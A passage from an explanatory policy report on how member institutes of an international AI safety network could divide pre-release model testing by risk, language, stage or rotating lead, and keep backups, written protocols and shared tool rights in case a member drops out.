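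If institutes take turns leading tests, more of them learn to run a whole test, and no government controls the agenda for long. But each new lead has to learn the job, and CSIS warned that rotation can be ineffective and favour whichever country is in charge. The Network hasn't really tried rotation for testing, since Britain and Singapore have led or co-led all three exercises.

The four ways hold up differently when something happens to the institute in charge of a piece of work:

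| Work divided by | It loses access to unreleased models | Its mandate changes | It leaves the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Nobody tests for that danger before release | The danger may go untested | Specialists and private test questions go with it |
| Language and region | Little changes, because most language tests can wait until release | Little changes, unless it drops language work | Its languages go untested, but the other tests continue |
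| Stage of work | The whole test stops if this institute ran the models | Its work may no longer fit the other stages | The test stops until another member takes over |
| Rotating lead | It uses open-weight models for its turn | The next lead can bring the subject back | The next lead starts early |

Dividing work by language and region is safest, but it doesn't determine who first develops a hacking test. The members will probably need to divide that work by risk and accept some fragility. A limited form of rotation could help. If Britain kept leading the hacking tests and a different institute assisted it each year, several members would learn the work without a change of lead.

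Dividing a test by stage is fine for a single exercise with a fixed end, but it is a poor permanent arrangement, particularly if the same institute always runs the models.

### How could members prepare for one of them dropping out?

The most direct protection is a second institute that can take over. In the earlier example, if B does one 60-day cyber test a year to stay in practice, it has time for only two language tests. A then has to do the other three, which leaves it time for only six cyber tests. Together they are back to seven cyber and five language tests, so keeping a backup cancels everything they gained by specialising.

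A written protocol could greatly reduce the time needed to maintain the backup. If A's instructions and code halved the time B needs for a cyber test, B could do one cyber test and three language tests a year. A would do eight cyber tests and two language tests, for a total of nine cyber tests and five language tests. Writing the instructions might take A 10 days, so it would do one fewer cyber test in the first year. If A later left, B could switch to cyber tests and do four a year instead of two.

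South Korea's and Singapore's scores were far apart even though they used the same tasks and settings, so the protocol has to specify more than those. The second institute should run the test without asking the first for help, so that both can see what the instructions leave out. It should also try some methods of its own, or it will miss the same things the first institute missed.

A backup institute doesn't help if the same decision stops both it and the lead institute. Export restrictions like those of June 2026 would cut off both a British lead and a Canadian or Japanese deputy from the models. Only an American institute would still have them, and its government might not let it share the results. Training more people wouldn't solve this, although a trained team could start work as soon as a model went on sale.

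Funding can cause a similar problem. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that Congress sets the American institute's funding each year, while Canada's institute had a five-year budget. It would make sense to pair an institute on annual funding with one whose funding is secure for longer, so that a single budget cut can't eliminate both.

Members could also promise to give notice, perhaps six months, before they drop a shared task. This would help most when a government changes its institute's mandate, but the institute would have to spend time on work its ministers no longer want. If A spends half of its 120 days on shared work, six months' notice commits it to about 30 of them. Some governments would refuse, and nobody could force the others to keep the promise, because the Network has no treaty. A smaller commitment, to finish the current test and hand over the records, might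 be easier to keep. Neither commitment would help much against a sudden loss of access.

Finally, the members should agree on who may keep using the tools. This is easy for published software such as Inspect, because other institutes already have copies. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the July tests or reuse the material, even though Kenya had written some of the tasks. Full joint ownership could be a nuisance if all ten members had to approve every change. It would be simpler to give each participant a permanent right to use and adapt the tools, and let one institute maintain the main version. Someone would still have to pay for maintenance if that institute left.

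Private test questions need more care, since each extra copy could leak. The lead institute could give one other member an encrypted copy, which that member could decrypt if the lead withdrew. A third party would have to hold the key, because a government that left in anger might refuse to hand it over.

Preparing a backup for everything would waste the time members save by dividing the work. A good rule would be to prepare one only where a gap of several months could do serious harm, as with hacking or biological weapons, and accept the delay elsewhere.

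Kenya could practise cheaply on a fraud test. It could run its own ten fraud tasks on an open-weight model, following Singapore's written instructions, with richer members paying for the computing. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested joint funding partly so that members without enough money could take part. If Kenya's results came close to Singapore's, the Network would have a second institute able to run this kind of test, and Kenya could repeat it when the next model came out.
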